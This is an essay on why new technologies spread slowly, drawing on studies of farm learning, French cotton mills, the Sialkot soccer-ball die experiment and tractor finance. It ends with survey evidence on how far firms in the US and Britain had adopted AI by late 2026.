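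Regions with little old equipment can overtake the others. In the model, a region with one standard deviation less waterpower reaches the average region's eventual level of steam use 38 years sooner. Part of this lead exists because steam was a better choice where water was expensive, which is separate from lock-in. But such a region also had fewer owners with a working water wheel to protect.

Hornbeck and colleagues suggest that heat pumps and renewable energy may spread slowly, as steam power did, because they are expensive to install but cheap to run, and they replace equipment that still works. They contrast these with cloud computing and large language models, which small firms can use without a large initial investment.

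## How users learn, and why workers may hold back a new method

A technology that is cheap to install can still spread slowly if users must first learn that it exists, whether it would be profitable in their own conditions, or how to run it well. Farmers can learn from an advertisement that a new seed exists, but not how it will do in their soil or how much fertilizer it will need there. They can find that out by planting it or by watching neighbors who have planted it. Economists call the first learning by doing and the second social learning.

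Users can take years to find out whether a method is profitable, because luck obscures the result. Suppose a new seed raises the average harvest by 10%, but weather and pests make harvests vary with a standard deviation of 30%. A farmer who compares the new harvests with the old average would need about 36 of them before the gain was twice the standard error (30%/√36 = 5%). If 36 neighbors each tried the seed and their luck was independent, one season would be enough. But neighbors share much of their weather, so they would need longer.

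### Why an S-curve does not prove learning

If a technology spreads through chance meetings between users and non-users, as Mansfield supposed, the number of these meetings is proportional to F × (1 − F), where F is the share of people who use it. This gives

yearly rise in F = b × F × (1 − F)

With b = 0.3, use rises 2.7 percentage points a year when F is 10%, 7.5 points when it is 50%, and 2.7 points again when it is 90%. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again near the end because few people are left to learn. The solution to this equation is the logistic curve, with steepness b.

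The earlier example of a machine whose threshold size fell by 5% a year gives almost the same curve without any learning. The table compares it with a contact model that has the same midpoint and the same 10–90 lag of 30 years:

| Year | Users if thresholds differ | Users if farmers learn by contact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 7% | 8% |
| 20 | 27% | 26% |
| 30 | 60% | 61% |
| 40 | 87% | 87% |
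| 50 | 98% | 97% |

No real survey of adoption would be accurate enough to show whether farmers were learning by contact or waiting until the machine was profitable on a farm of their size. The difference matters because an information campaign would speed up adoption only in the first case.

Knowing who talks to whom doesn't settle the question either. A 1957 study by the sociologist James Coleman and his colleagues linked doctors' adoption of a new antibiotic to their contacts with other doctors. But doctors who know each other may also see the same salesman, and Conley and Udry (2008), in *Learning About a New Technology*, cite a later reanalysis which argued that the effect vanishes once marketing is taken into account.

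### Farmers in India and Ghana

One way around this problem is to look at what farmers earn from a technology as well as whether they adopt it. If farmers are still learning how to grow a new seed, it should become more profitable as they gain experience. In *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, Foster and Rosenzweig (1995) tested this with a nationally representative sample of rural Indian households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds were spreading. They found that poor knowledge of how to manage the seeds was a significant barrier to adoption, and that the barrier shrank as farmers gained experience.

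Social learning can itself delay adoption. A farmer who tries a new seed bears the whole risk, while the neighbors learn from the result without taking any, so each farmer has a reason to let someone else go first.

Foster and Rosenzweig did not know which farmers exchanged advice, so they had to treat the whole village as the source of information. Conley and Udry collected this data in southern Ghana, where farmers who had grown maize and cassava for nearby cities were starting to grow pineapples for export to Europe. Pineapples needed much more fertilizer than those crops, and farmers did not know how much was best. Conley and Udry asked them whom they turned to for farming advice, and recorded what they planted, spent and harvested.

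Farmers planted at different times of year, so news about fertilizer reached each of them on different dates. Conley and Udry could therefore check whether a farmer changed his fertilizer use just after one of his contacts had a surprisingly good or bad harvest. They found that:

- when contacts who used about as much fertilizer as he did earned less than expected, he was more likely to change the amount;
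- when contacts who used more fertilizer earned more than expected, he used more, and when the successful ones had used less, he used less;
- he responded much more strongly if he had only recently started growing pineapples;
- he paid more attention to experienced growers and to farmers about as wealthy as himself.

Good weather could lead neighbors to use more fertilizer at the same time even if none was copying another. Conley and Udry therefore controlled for what nearby farmers did, whether or not they exchanged advice, as well as for soil, credit and family ties. They also applied the method to maize and cassava, which farmers there had long known how to grow, and found no sign of learning. This makes it much less likely that the pineapple results came from shared weather or some other flaw in the method.

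The study is strong evidence that farmers learn from each other how to use a technology, but weaker evidence that learning determines how fast a technology spreads, because the farmers adjusting their fertilizer had already started growing pineapples. The results also may not hold for other crops and places. Conley and Udry cite an experiment in western Kenya in which researchers told randomly chosen farmers how profitable fertilizer was and followed those farmers' contacts. Information had very little effect on fertilizer use there, whether it came from neighbors or from a farmer's own experience.

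### Early cotton mills in France

Factory owners may have even more to learn, since they have to organize a workforce around the machines. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, studied French cotton spinning, which moved from workers' homes into factories when it was mechanized. By 1806 French workshops were making spinning machines and people across the country knew about them, but hardly anyone knew how to lay out a mill, carry power to every floor or manage the workers. Most early owners whose backgrounds are known had been traders, bankers or commercial employees.

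The researchers compared a government survey of 340 cotton mills in 1806 with a census from around 1840. They did the same for metallurgy and paper milling, which also adopted new machines in this period but had already operated in plants for centuries.

| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the first survey | 1806 | 1811 | 1794 |
| Growth in output per worker by about 1840 | 127% | 97% | 39% |
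| Plants in the first survey that survived to about 1840 | 5% | 38% | 12% |

(Juhász and colleagues give the growth figures as 82%, 68% and 33%, but these are changes in the logarithm of output per worker.)

In 1806, a cotton mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2, because output per worker had nearly quadrupled at the 10th percentile but risen by only about 40% at the 90th. In the other two industries, more and less productive plants improved at more similar rates.

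Few bad mills improved; most closed, and better mills replaced them. This pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone learned, because competition would remove the worst mills even if every new owner were guessing. But if new owners had only been guessing, their mills would have been no better than the old ones. In 1806, mills below the median age of three years were more than 50% more productive than older ones, even after the researchers accounted for differences in size and in the type and number of machines. If the main difficulty had been learning to run the machines, the older mills should have been ahead. By 1840 the younger mills' advantage had disappeared.

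Floor plans of 59 mills also suggest that owners were learning how to build them. Those built before 1820 had up to seven floors and ranged from long and narrow to square. Later mills mostly had about three floors and were about twice as long as wide. Tall mills were dangerous in a fire, and a long building suited rows of machines. The surviving plans probably come mainly from larger mills, so they may understate how much owners experimented.

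Knowledge seems to have spread locally. In 1806, cotton mills farther from a mill in the most productive tenth were much less productive, even within the same administrative district. This relationship was much weaker in the other industries, and by 1840 it had nearly disappeared in cotton. The pattern could partly reflect unmeasured local advantages, but there are also records of how the knowledge traveled. English engineers came to Toulouse to build one mill, and other local owners then hired some of them. At Amiens, a public body paid to install English machines in one firm on condition that it share its methods.

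A mill owner who discovered a better layout often could not use it without a new building. Learning therefore helped new firms more than established ones, and the industry took decades to improve even though the machines were widely known.

Owners also had to find a new way to pay workers. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill the whole production line set the pace, so it was hard to tell how much each worker contributed. Some employers paid whole teams or hired entire families. By one estimate, it took two generations to develop efficient ways of managing labor in cotton mills.

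### The soccer-ball experiment

A poorly chosen pay system can also stop an owner from learning that a new tool works. Manufacturers in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million soccer balls a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a tool for these manufacturers and gave it to some of them at random (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017).

A standard ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a worker cuts from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Pentagons, unlike hexagons, don't fit together without gaps, so cutters wasted 20–24% of each sheet used for pentagons. After seeing a video of a Chinese factory, one of the researchers helped design a die that packs the pentagons more tightly, raising the number cut from each sheet from about 250 to at least 272. Mathematicians had published the packing pattern in 1990.

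For the median firm, the die reduced the cost of material for pentagons by 6.8% and total costs by about 1%. Profit margins averaged about 8%, so this was a useful saving. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and the firm paid for all the extra time, its costs would fall by 0.8%, or about $413 a month. The median firm could recover the cost of the die and related changes in 43 days.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die and a demonstration to 35 firms. Another 18 received $300 in cash, and 79 received nothing. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with the die. One firm that received nothing had also passed 1,000. It was among the largest in the city and eventually bought 40 dies.

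These 35 firms knew about the die, had it for free, and needed to change little else to use it, so the usual explanations did not fit. When the researchers asked why they weren't using it, 10 of the 18 firms that answered said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling.

More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, and the die slowed cutters down, at least at first. If pentagons take a third of the cutting time and cutting them takes twice as long with the die, a cutter on an unchanged piece rate earns 25% less an hour. In later tests, cutting a sheet with the die took only 27% longer and yielded more pentagons, which implies a loss of about 5% in hourly earnings. But the cutters couldn't know that in advance, and they gained nothing from saving leather. The large firm that bought 40 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus.

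Some cutters misled their employers. One told the researchers privately that he got 10 to 12 extra pentagons from each sheet, but then told the owner he got two to four. When the owner asked him to demonstrate, he cut 275 pentagons from one sheet. The firm later adopted the die.

Owners had some reason to trust their cutters, even knowing what the cutters stood to lose. A cutter paid by the piece would welcome a faster tool and reject one that was slow and saved nothing, and the owner would agree in both cases. Their interests conflicted only over a tool that saved material but took more time. An owner who expected few such tools would usually do well to follow the cutter's advice.

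### Paying workers to reveal what they know

In September 2013 the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They reminded every firm about the die and offered another demonstration. In 15 firms, chosen at random, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered bonuses to one cutter ($150) and one printer ($120), about a month's earnings for each. To earn the full amount, the workers had to show the owner that they could work well with the new die or the panels it cut.

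Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of those offered the bonuses had adopted it. None of the others had, though one did in the following six months.

The samples are small, but chance probably doesn't explain the difference. If five of the 26 firms were going to adopt anyway, the probability that all five would be in the bonus group is about 2%. Atkin and colleagues estimate that offering the bonuses raised adoption by 32 percentage points in the short run and 27 points after about a year. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, and the later result is not statistically significant under a stricter definition of adoption.

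The bonuses are unlikely to have worked by covering the cost of switching to the die, because most firms would have recovered that cost within a few months. The die would have been a bad investment for them only at interest rates of at least 14% a *month*, and they reported rates of 9–25% a year. The effect of the bonus is harder to separate from the effect of explaining the conflict to the owner, because the same firms received both.

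In 1994, firms began using an earlier die that cut two pentagons at once instead of one. It saved time but no leather, so cutters paid by the piece gained from it. All 14 owners who remembered how quickly they adopted it said they did so within six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance. Memories from about twenty years earlier may be unreliable, but the contrast with the later die is large, and both cases involve the same industry and kind of worker.

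Owners could have solved the problem by raising the piece rate. Cutters' pay was under 1% of costs, so fully compensating them for cutting pentagons at half speed would have raised total costs by only about 0.15%. But firms seldom changed their rates. Of 24 firms with complete records, 10 left the head cutter's rate unchanged for 13 months while prices rose by 8.4%. Some owners hadn't thought of paying more for using the die, and the most common reason owners gave for not doing so was that workers would then expect extra pay for other changes.

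### Management practices in Indian textile mills

A lack of information may also explain why many Indian textile firms did not use management practices that were common elsewhere and seemed cheap to introduce. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues provided consultants to randomly chosen plants, which let them measure the effect of better management. They concluded that missing information was an important reason why firms had not improved sooner. They also suggested that weak competition had let badly managed firms survive.

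Atkin and colleagues think conflicts like the one in Sialkot could explain why such information was missing. A consultant can tell an owner about a practice that nobody in the firm knows, but can also report what employees have withheld. A consultant's success therefore doesn't show whether the firm lacked the knowledge or its employees kept it from the owner. In Sialkot, weak competition was probably not the main problem, because the firms sold almost everything in export markets that appeared to be quite competitive.

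### How far the results apply to other firms

Large firms in rich countries can also be slow to adopt new technology. Atkin and colleagues cite Edwin Mansfield's finding that major American iron and steel companies took more than ten years to reach 50% adoption of two important technologies. But this doesn't show that their workers were hiding anything, and many firms in rich countries differ from those in Sialkot. Salaried workers don't directly lose pay when a tool slows them down, and larger firms may have engineers who can test a tool without relying on the people who will use it.

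Even salaried workers may keep quiet about a faster way to do a job, because they expect higher targets once a manager learns of it or fear that the firm will need fewer of them. The cutters in Sialkot had no reason to fear for their jobs, since the new die required slightly more labor. Resistance could be stronger where a technology replaces workers, and a bonus of one month's pay would be much less likely to overcome it.

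The experiment also can't show how long the delay would have lasted. The researchers followed the firms for about two and a half years, and one firm without the bonus adopted the die near the end. The others may have adopted it later as they saw competitors using it, in which case the bonus only sped up adoption.

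## Credit, risk and farm tenancy

A farmer may know that a machine would be profitable and still be unable to buy it, or afraid to. He must pay for it at the start, but the savings come over several years. If he doesn't have enough cash, he needs a loan, and a lender who doubts that he will repay may refuse or insist on quick repayment. Even a farmer who can borrow may decide not to, because after a bad harvest the debt could cost him the farm.

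Suppose a tractor costs $1,000, lasts ten years and saves a 160-acre farm $200 a year in wages and feed. At 6% interest, those savings are worth about $1,470 today, so the tractor is a good investment. The farmer pays $200 in cash and borrows the other $800 at 6%, to repay in two yearly installments of $436. In a poor year, sales fall by 30%:

| | Normal year | Poor year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,600 | $1,120 |
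| Farm and household expenses | $900 | $900 |
| Cash before the loan payment | $700 | $220 |
| Cash left if the loan runs for two years | $264 | −$216 |
| Cash left if the loan runs for ten years | $591 | $111 |

Without the tractor, expenses would be $1,100, and the farmer would end the poor year with $20 left. With the two-year loan, he is $216 short. Halving the interest rate would reduce the payment by only $18, but spreading the loan over ten years would reduce it by more than $300.

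Farmers may not make this purchase because they can't raise the money, or because they can but are afraid to risk it. Cash would solve the first problem, while the second calls for insurance or a guaranteed crop price.

### Corn Belt tractors and the New Deal

Clarke (1991), in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, blamed both problems for the slow spread of tractors in Illinois and Iowa. She put the Corn Belt threshold at 100 acres and found that half of the farms above it had no tractor in 1929. Even during the Depression, the share of farmers with a tractor rose from 25% to 40%.

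Horses ate feed that the farmer grew, whereas a tractor burned fuel that he had to buy, often while he was also paying off a loan. If crop prices collapsed, he could still feed his horses, an advantage that a simple cost comparison leaves out. Clarke also found that large farms without tractors were more common where farmers had little cash and heavy mortgages.

Clarke credits the later surge to the New Deal. *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture* (Clarke 1992) describes how farm credit changed. In the 1920s farmers paid about 6% interest, and only one farm loan in twelve ran for more than ten years. The Farm Credit Administration, created in 1933, expanded a system of federal banks that offered mortgages at 3.5–4% for 30 to 40 years. Private lenders later improved their terms to compete.

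In the same year, the government set up the Commodity Credit Corporation, whose loans to farmers effectively set a minimum price for their crops. In the example above, if sales fell because of low prices, a price floor that limited the fall to 15% would leave the farmer with $24 after paying the installment on the two-year loan. A third program, the Agricultural Adjustment Administration, paid farmers to plant less. Clarke thought it mattered less for tractors than the other two did.

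Gross doubts that credit explains the delay. Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the first to buy tractors in the 1920s, although wheat prices had collapsed after the First World War and foreclosure rates were near 50%. Gross doesn't say what period that rate covers, but it is presumably a total over many years. Nationally, Clarke's figures show at most about 40 foreclosures per 1,000 farms in any year from 1912 to 1980.

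The Dakotas show that financial trouble did not prevent a region from mechanizing when tractors suited its main crop. They are weaker evidence about the Corn Belt, where a Fordson saved much less and a farmer had less reason to risk debt for one. Some of the Dakota foreclosures may also have come after farmers bought their tractors, which would support Clarke's view that borrowing was dangerous.

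Gross also quotes White's remark that farmers who supposedly couldn't get a tractor loan were "cheerfully buying automobiles for cash". Around 1930, roughly 80% of Midwestern farms had a car and only 25% had a tractor. Ford and International Harvester also offered credit to tractor buyers. This is good evidence that many farmers could have financed a tractor. It is weaker evidence about whether they feared debt, because someone who pays cash for a car has no installments to meet in a bad year.

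Clarke's evidence also has weaknesses. Her threshold was probably too low for corn farms. Farmers with little cash may also have had poorer land, and so less to gain from a tractor. The New Deal programs began just as general-purpose tractors were replacing the Fordson type, so either could explain the timing of the surge.

*The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005) tested the effect of the programs more directly, using data on federal loans and payments in 3,018 counties. A simple comparison showed no clear link between farm loans and growth in the number of tractors. But the government tended to lend more where farmers were in trouble, and those farmers bought fewer tractors, so the comparison could hide a real benefit from the loans.

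They therefore looked for influences on federal money that should not have affected tractor purchases in other ways, such as which congressmen sat on key committees. Using these, they found that each extra dollar of loans per person on farms was associated with about 0.5% more growth in tractors over the decade. The standard deviation of loans across counties was about $76 per person, which implies a difference of roughly 40% in the number of tractors. The estimated effect of payments for planting less was about a quarter as large per dollar and could easily be due to chance.

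The estimate for loans supports Clarke, but it is shaky. Committee seats did not predict where the loans went, so the result depends largely on a county's latitude and longitude, which Fishback and colleagues used to identify frontier areas. Location could have affected tractor purchases in other ways, even after their adjustments for soil, weather and crops. Committee seats and location together predicted lending only weakly, which makes the size of the effect unreliable. The study does not test Clarke's argument about price floors.

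### Cash and insurance in Ghana

Karlan, Osei and colleagues (2014), in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, used an experiment to separate the effect of a shortage of money from the effect of fearing a bad year. They studied farmers growing rain-fed maize in northern Ghana, most of whom said that lack of capital kept them from investing more.

In the first year, the researchers randomly divided 502 households into four groups. One received an average of $420 in cash. Another received free insurance that paid out if a nearby gauge recorded too much or too little rain. A third received both, and the fourth received neither.

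If farmers lacked only money, cash should have raised their farm spending. Insurance should have slightly lowered it, because people who expect money later have a reason to spend more on their households now. If farmers worried mainly about drought, insurance should have raised farm spending and cash should have had little effect.

The results combine this experiment with a larger one the next year, in which the researchers sold insurance at randomly chosen prices. Farmers with neither cash nor insurance spent an average of $2,058 on their farms, including the value of family labor. The table shows how much more the others spent:

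| | Extra farm spending |
|---|---|
| Insurance only | $266 |
| Cash only | $2 |
| Both | $338 |

Insured farmers cultivated about one acre more than uninsured farmers, who averaged about six acres. Uninsured farmers spent an average of $189 on preparing the land, and insured farmers spent $26 more, mostly on renting tractors. Farmers had to decide how much land to prepare before any insurance payout, so the payouts can't explain the extra acreage.

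The estimated effect of cash on total spending has a margin of error of about $290, so cash may have raised total spending as much as insurance did. Cash clearly raised spending on fertilizer and other chemicals, by $56. The insurance result is stronger evidence that credit was not the main constraint, because insured farmers received no money at planting time and still found more to invest.

The experiment does not show that the farmers were right to invest more. Their harvests were worth an estimated $104 more, which is less than the extra investment cost and statistically indistinguishable from zero. More than half of that cost was family labor, which Karlan and colleagues valued at local wages, perhaps too high a rate. The weather in those two seasons may also have been unusual. In separate trials in the region, an extra $60 of fertilizer and the labor to apply it raised the value of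 an acre's harvest by $215, yet the median farmer in the experiment's comparison group used no chemicals.

We can also learn little from these results about buying expensive machines. A farmer can sell a goat to rent a tractor for a few more acres, but buying a tractor costs far more than the $420 grant. Lack of credit could prevent that purchase even if it hardly affects rentals.

Insurance can spread slowly too. When the price equaled the expected payout, 40–50% of farmers bought some, but in the second year only 10–20% bought it at prices high enough to cover a seller's costs. Farmers were more likely to buy after they or people they knew received a payout, and less likely after a good season in which their policy paid nothing. They also had reason to be cautious, because a crop can fail even when the rain gauge shows nothing unusual.

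### Tenancy and cheap labor in the cotton South

In the cotton South, even a landowner who could afford a tractor might have had little use for one. The economic historian Warren Whatley, whose research Fishback and colleagues summarize, traced this to the harvest, when workers still picked cotton by hand and landowners far from cities had trouble hiring enough of them. To keep workers through the harvest, many landowners gave families a plot to farm in return for a share of the crop, which a family would lose if it left early.

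Suppose a plantation needs 20 families to pick its cotton but only eight to plow and plant if it has a tractor. If the other 12 families leave in the spring, much of the crop will go unpicked. If they stay, the landowner still has to give them their share of the crop, so the tractor saves nothing on their labor. A tractor would save more on a farm that hired workers by the day and could find pickers in the autumn.

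Whatley found that in 1930, tractors in the cotton South were concentrated in areas with many farms of at least 260 acres, and that such farms were scarcer where share tenancy was common. He chose 260 acres because that cutoff best predicted tractor ownership, so the close fit is not independent evidence that farms needed to be that large.

Another economic historian, Lee Alston, agreed that tractors were rarer where tenancy was common but thought tractors had reduced tenancy. A tractor made hired workers easier to supervise, so a landowner who bought one had less need for tenants. Landowners could also change their contracts, and some charged tenants for using a tractor or cut their share of the crop. If contracts were that flexible, tenancy should not have kept farms from adopting a profitable machine for long.

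The correlation fits both arguments. Many southern farms also had no suitable tractor to buy until 1934, when, according to White, International Harvester began selling a small general-purpose model that could replace a single horse or mule. The lack of a suitable tractor would have delayed mechanization on small farms whatever contracts their owners used.

The Mississippi flood of 1927 provides better evidence that cheap labor caused some of the delay, because landowners in the flooded counties turned to more capital-intensive farming after losing Black workers. Hornbeck and Naidu add that landowners had tried to stop these workers from leaving, which suggests they did not think mechanizing was better while cheap labor was available.

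The flood also destroyed property, and landowners who had to replace it may have chosen more modern equipment, like the millers who switched to steam after a fire. But that would probably have produced a quick change, whereas Hornbeck and Naidu found a gradual one. The flood probably didn't leave landowners with more money to invest, so lack of finance was probably not the main reason they had used so little machinery before.

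Losing workers does not always encourage mechanization. Fishback and colleagues estimate that tractors spread faster in counties with more public works and relief spending, and suggest that these programs kept people in the area who could help with the harvest. A labor shortage makes saving work in the spring more valuable, but it also makes the harvest harder as long as the crop has to be picked by hand. The effect of the flood may therefore not hold everywhere that farm workers leave.

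### When finance is the obstacle

Lack of money and low returns often occur together, so it is easy to blame the wrong one when a farmer doesn't buy a machine. If the tractor in the opening example saved the same amount per acre on a 60-acre farm, it would save only $75 a year. Those savings would have a present value of about $550, far less than the $1,000 price. The farm's owner may well have little cash and poor access to credit, but a loan would not make the tractor worth buying.

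The best test of whether credit or risk is holding back investment is to give people money or protection from risk while the machine, its price and wages stay the same. If they then invest more, a lack of money or protection was holding them back, although the investment may still be a poor one. If they spend the money on something else, they probably had better uses for it. Karlan and colleagues could run this test, but history didn't provide one in the Corn Belt of the 1930s, where credit, crop prices, wages and tractors all changed within a few years.

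Finance is most likely to delay the adoption of a profitable machine when the machine takes years to pay for itself, the lender wants repayment sooner, and the buyer's income can fall sharply. Hiring the machine eases this problem, and so does paying monthly for a service such as AI, where the supplier finances the equipment. Finance cannot explain why firms in Sialkot ignored a die they had received for free.

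In the Corn Belt, poor tractor design was probably a larger obstacle than finance until general-purpose models became common, since a farmer who borrowed to buy a Fordson would still have had a tractor unsuited to cultivating corn. Finance may have mattered more in the early 1930s, when better tractors were on sale but farm incomes had collapsed. But farm wages had fallen by half, so many farmers who could not afford a tractor also had less to gain from one.

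## How far AI has spread through firms by late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, about a quarter of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Other surveys give much higher figures, mainly because they count different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three from late 2025:

| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
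| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI | 78% |

The last figure is an employment-weighted share, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of workers. Suppose nine firms with 10 workers each don't use AI, and one firm with 910 workers does. Only 10% of the firms use AI, but the employment-weighted share is 91%, even if just a few people at the large firm use it. US employment is also concentrated in large firms. Those with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers.

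Allen thinks such differences in who is sampled and how firms are weighted are probably the main reason the estimates disagree. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, calculated both an unweighted and an employment-weighted rate from the same Census answers for the winter of 2025–26, and got 18% and 32%. This suggests that weighting explains only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%.

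Much of the rest probably comes from what people count as use. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function. Some firms evidently don't count an employee's use of a chatbot as the firm using AI. Executives may also feel pressure to say their company uses it. About a tenth of the Census respondents said they didn't know, but leaving them out would only raise the 18% to about 20%.

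Payment records avoid these problems but have others. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, checks whether its customers paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% did in September 2026. This figure covers only Ramp's customers, although the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes it as more than half of all businesses. It also leaves out free tools and AI built into other software, which should make it lower than a survey's figure. Yet it was more than twice the Census figure for that month, so Ramp's customers are probably unusually keen on AI.

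### The newest Census figures

In the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, the Census figure for the share of firms using AI was 25.0%, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 28.2% expected to be using AI within six months, a total that includes most current users. Actual use was recently 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months before.

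Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated the rates by firm size, averaged over the six surveys to October 4:

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, size makes almost no difference to AI use, as one would expect of a tool with a low fixed cost. The higher rates among large firms are harder to interpret, because a firm with 300 employees has more people and departments that might use AI. It is therefore more likely to report using it, even if each department is no more likely to use it than a small firm is.

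AI use varies more by industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use in the two weeks to May 3, 2026, at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Within the information sector, Lichtenberg reports rates above 60% for computing and publishing firms.

Census Bureau figures on business AI use from before and after November 2025 aren't directly comparable, because the bureau broadened its question. Until then it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". By that measure, use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. The bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to over 17% within a few weeks. The rate rose by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services, according to Allen.

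The second change came in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The question now uses that name, with a note that it used to be called AI, and has a longer list of examples, such as forecasting and setting prices. The strange name might lead some firms to answer no, while the longer list might lead others to answer yes by reminding them of something they use.

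Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results from before and after the survey's wording changed. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0%. It had been rising by about half a point per survey since July, so both new figures are slightly below the trend. But the rate also fell by 1.4 points between two surveys early in 2026, when the wording stayed the same. The bureau surveys a different sixth of its sample each time, and only two of the six groups had answered the new question by November 1. There was no large break, but these results can't rule out one of about a point.

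A more general weakness is that only about 10% of the businesses the bureau contacted responded during the winter of 2025–26, according to Bonney and colleagues. The sample still included about 117,000 firms, so chance errors are small. But a large sample doesn't correct the bias that arises if firms that use AI are more or less willing than others to answer government surveys.

### What firms use AI for

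That winter, the Census Bureau also asked firms which of 15 business functions they used AI in. Of those that used it, 57% named three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Few used it in production or distribution. Where workers used generative AI, by far the most common task was writing or editing.

Most firms that adopted AI did not reorganize to use it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 64% of adopters changed nothing about the business, 15% trained existing staff, 15% set up new workflows, and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. In the terms used earlier for fraud detection and online stores, nearly all of these adoptions are point solutions.

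AI had taken over a task from an employee at only about a tenth of the firms using it. Of those firms, 7.1% said it had taken over "a large number" of tasks, up from 2.4% two years earlier. Since about a fifth of all US firms used AI, roughly one in 700 reported that it had taken over a large number of tasks.

The bureau also asked how AI had affected total employment at the firm over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% said it had increased employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Two years earlier the figures were 2.8% and 2.6%. (These are presumably percentages of firms that use AI, since in the first survey more firms reported a change than the roughly 5% of all firms that used AI at the time.)

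Job cuts may be rare partly because AI use is shallow. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report cuts if they used AI in more functions or had spent more on adapting their operations to it. After accounting for both factors, they found no such link for use by individual workers. This is only a correlation, and a firm determined to cut costs might both install AI widely and lay people off.

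### British firms

The pattern in Britain is similar. AI use among businesses with at least ten employees rose from 12% to 35% between 2023 and 2026, according to official figures cited in The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). Over the same three years, the number of AI tools per adopter rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 (Hale, *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*, 2026).

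The British government has also commissioned two surveys of AI adoption and the barriers to it. The second, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), was a telephone survey of 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. Ingham (2026) reports that 32% used AI, up from 16% a year earlier, in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

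In the first survey, 5% of businesses were planning to adopt AI and 80% were neither using it nor planning to, according to the Technopolis Group, which helped to run the survey. If the two surveys are comparable, at least 11 of the 16 points of growth in adoption came from firms with no plans to adopt. So whatever had been holding those firms back didn't last very long. Farmers without a tractor in 1920 often stayed without one for decades, but a firm that doesn't use AI today may start next month, at least in a small way, because it needs little more than a subscription.

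### Effects on jobs and productivity

Executives report even less effect than this light use would suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

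The three-year period makes this result less surprising, because it begins around the release of ChatGPT and many of the firms would have adopted AI only towards the end, when the tools were much better. An executive would also struggle to notice a 1% gain among the usual changes in sales. The answers are good evidence against large effects at most firms by the end of 2025, but they provide little evidence about small effects or about tools released since.

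Some firms are probably making investments that will pay off later, as in the productivity J-curve. But that explanation applies only to firms that are reorganizing, and most American adopters told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. American executives predicted a larger productivity gain of 2.25%, which is still less than 1% a year. American employees, asked the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

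Reports from large companies are somewhat more positive. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in mid-2026, more than a third of them at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI, and 37% credited it with some improvement in profits, according to Benaich. Large organizations are also moving faster with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at large organizations said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure at smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

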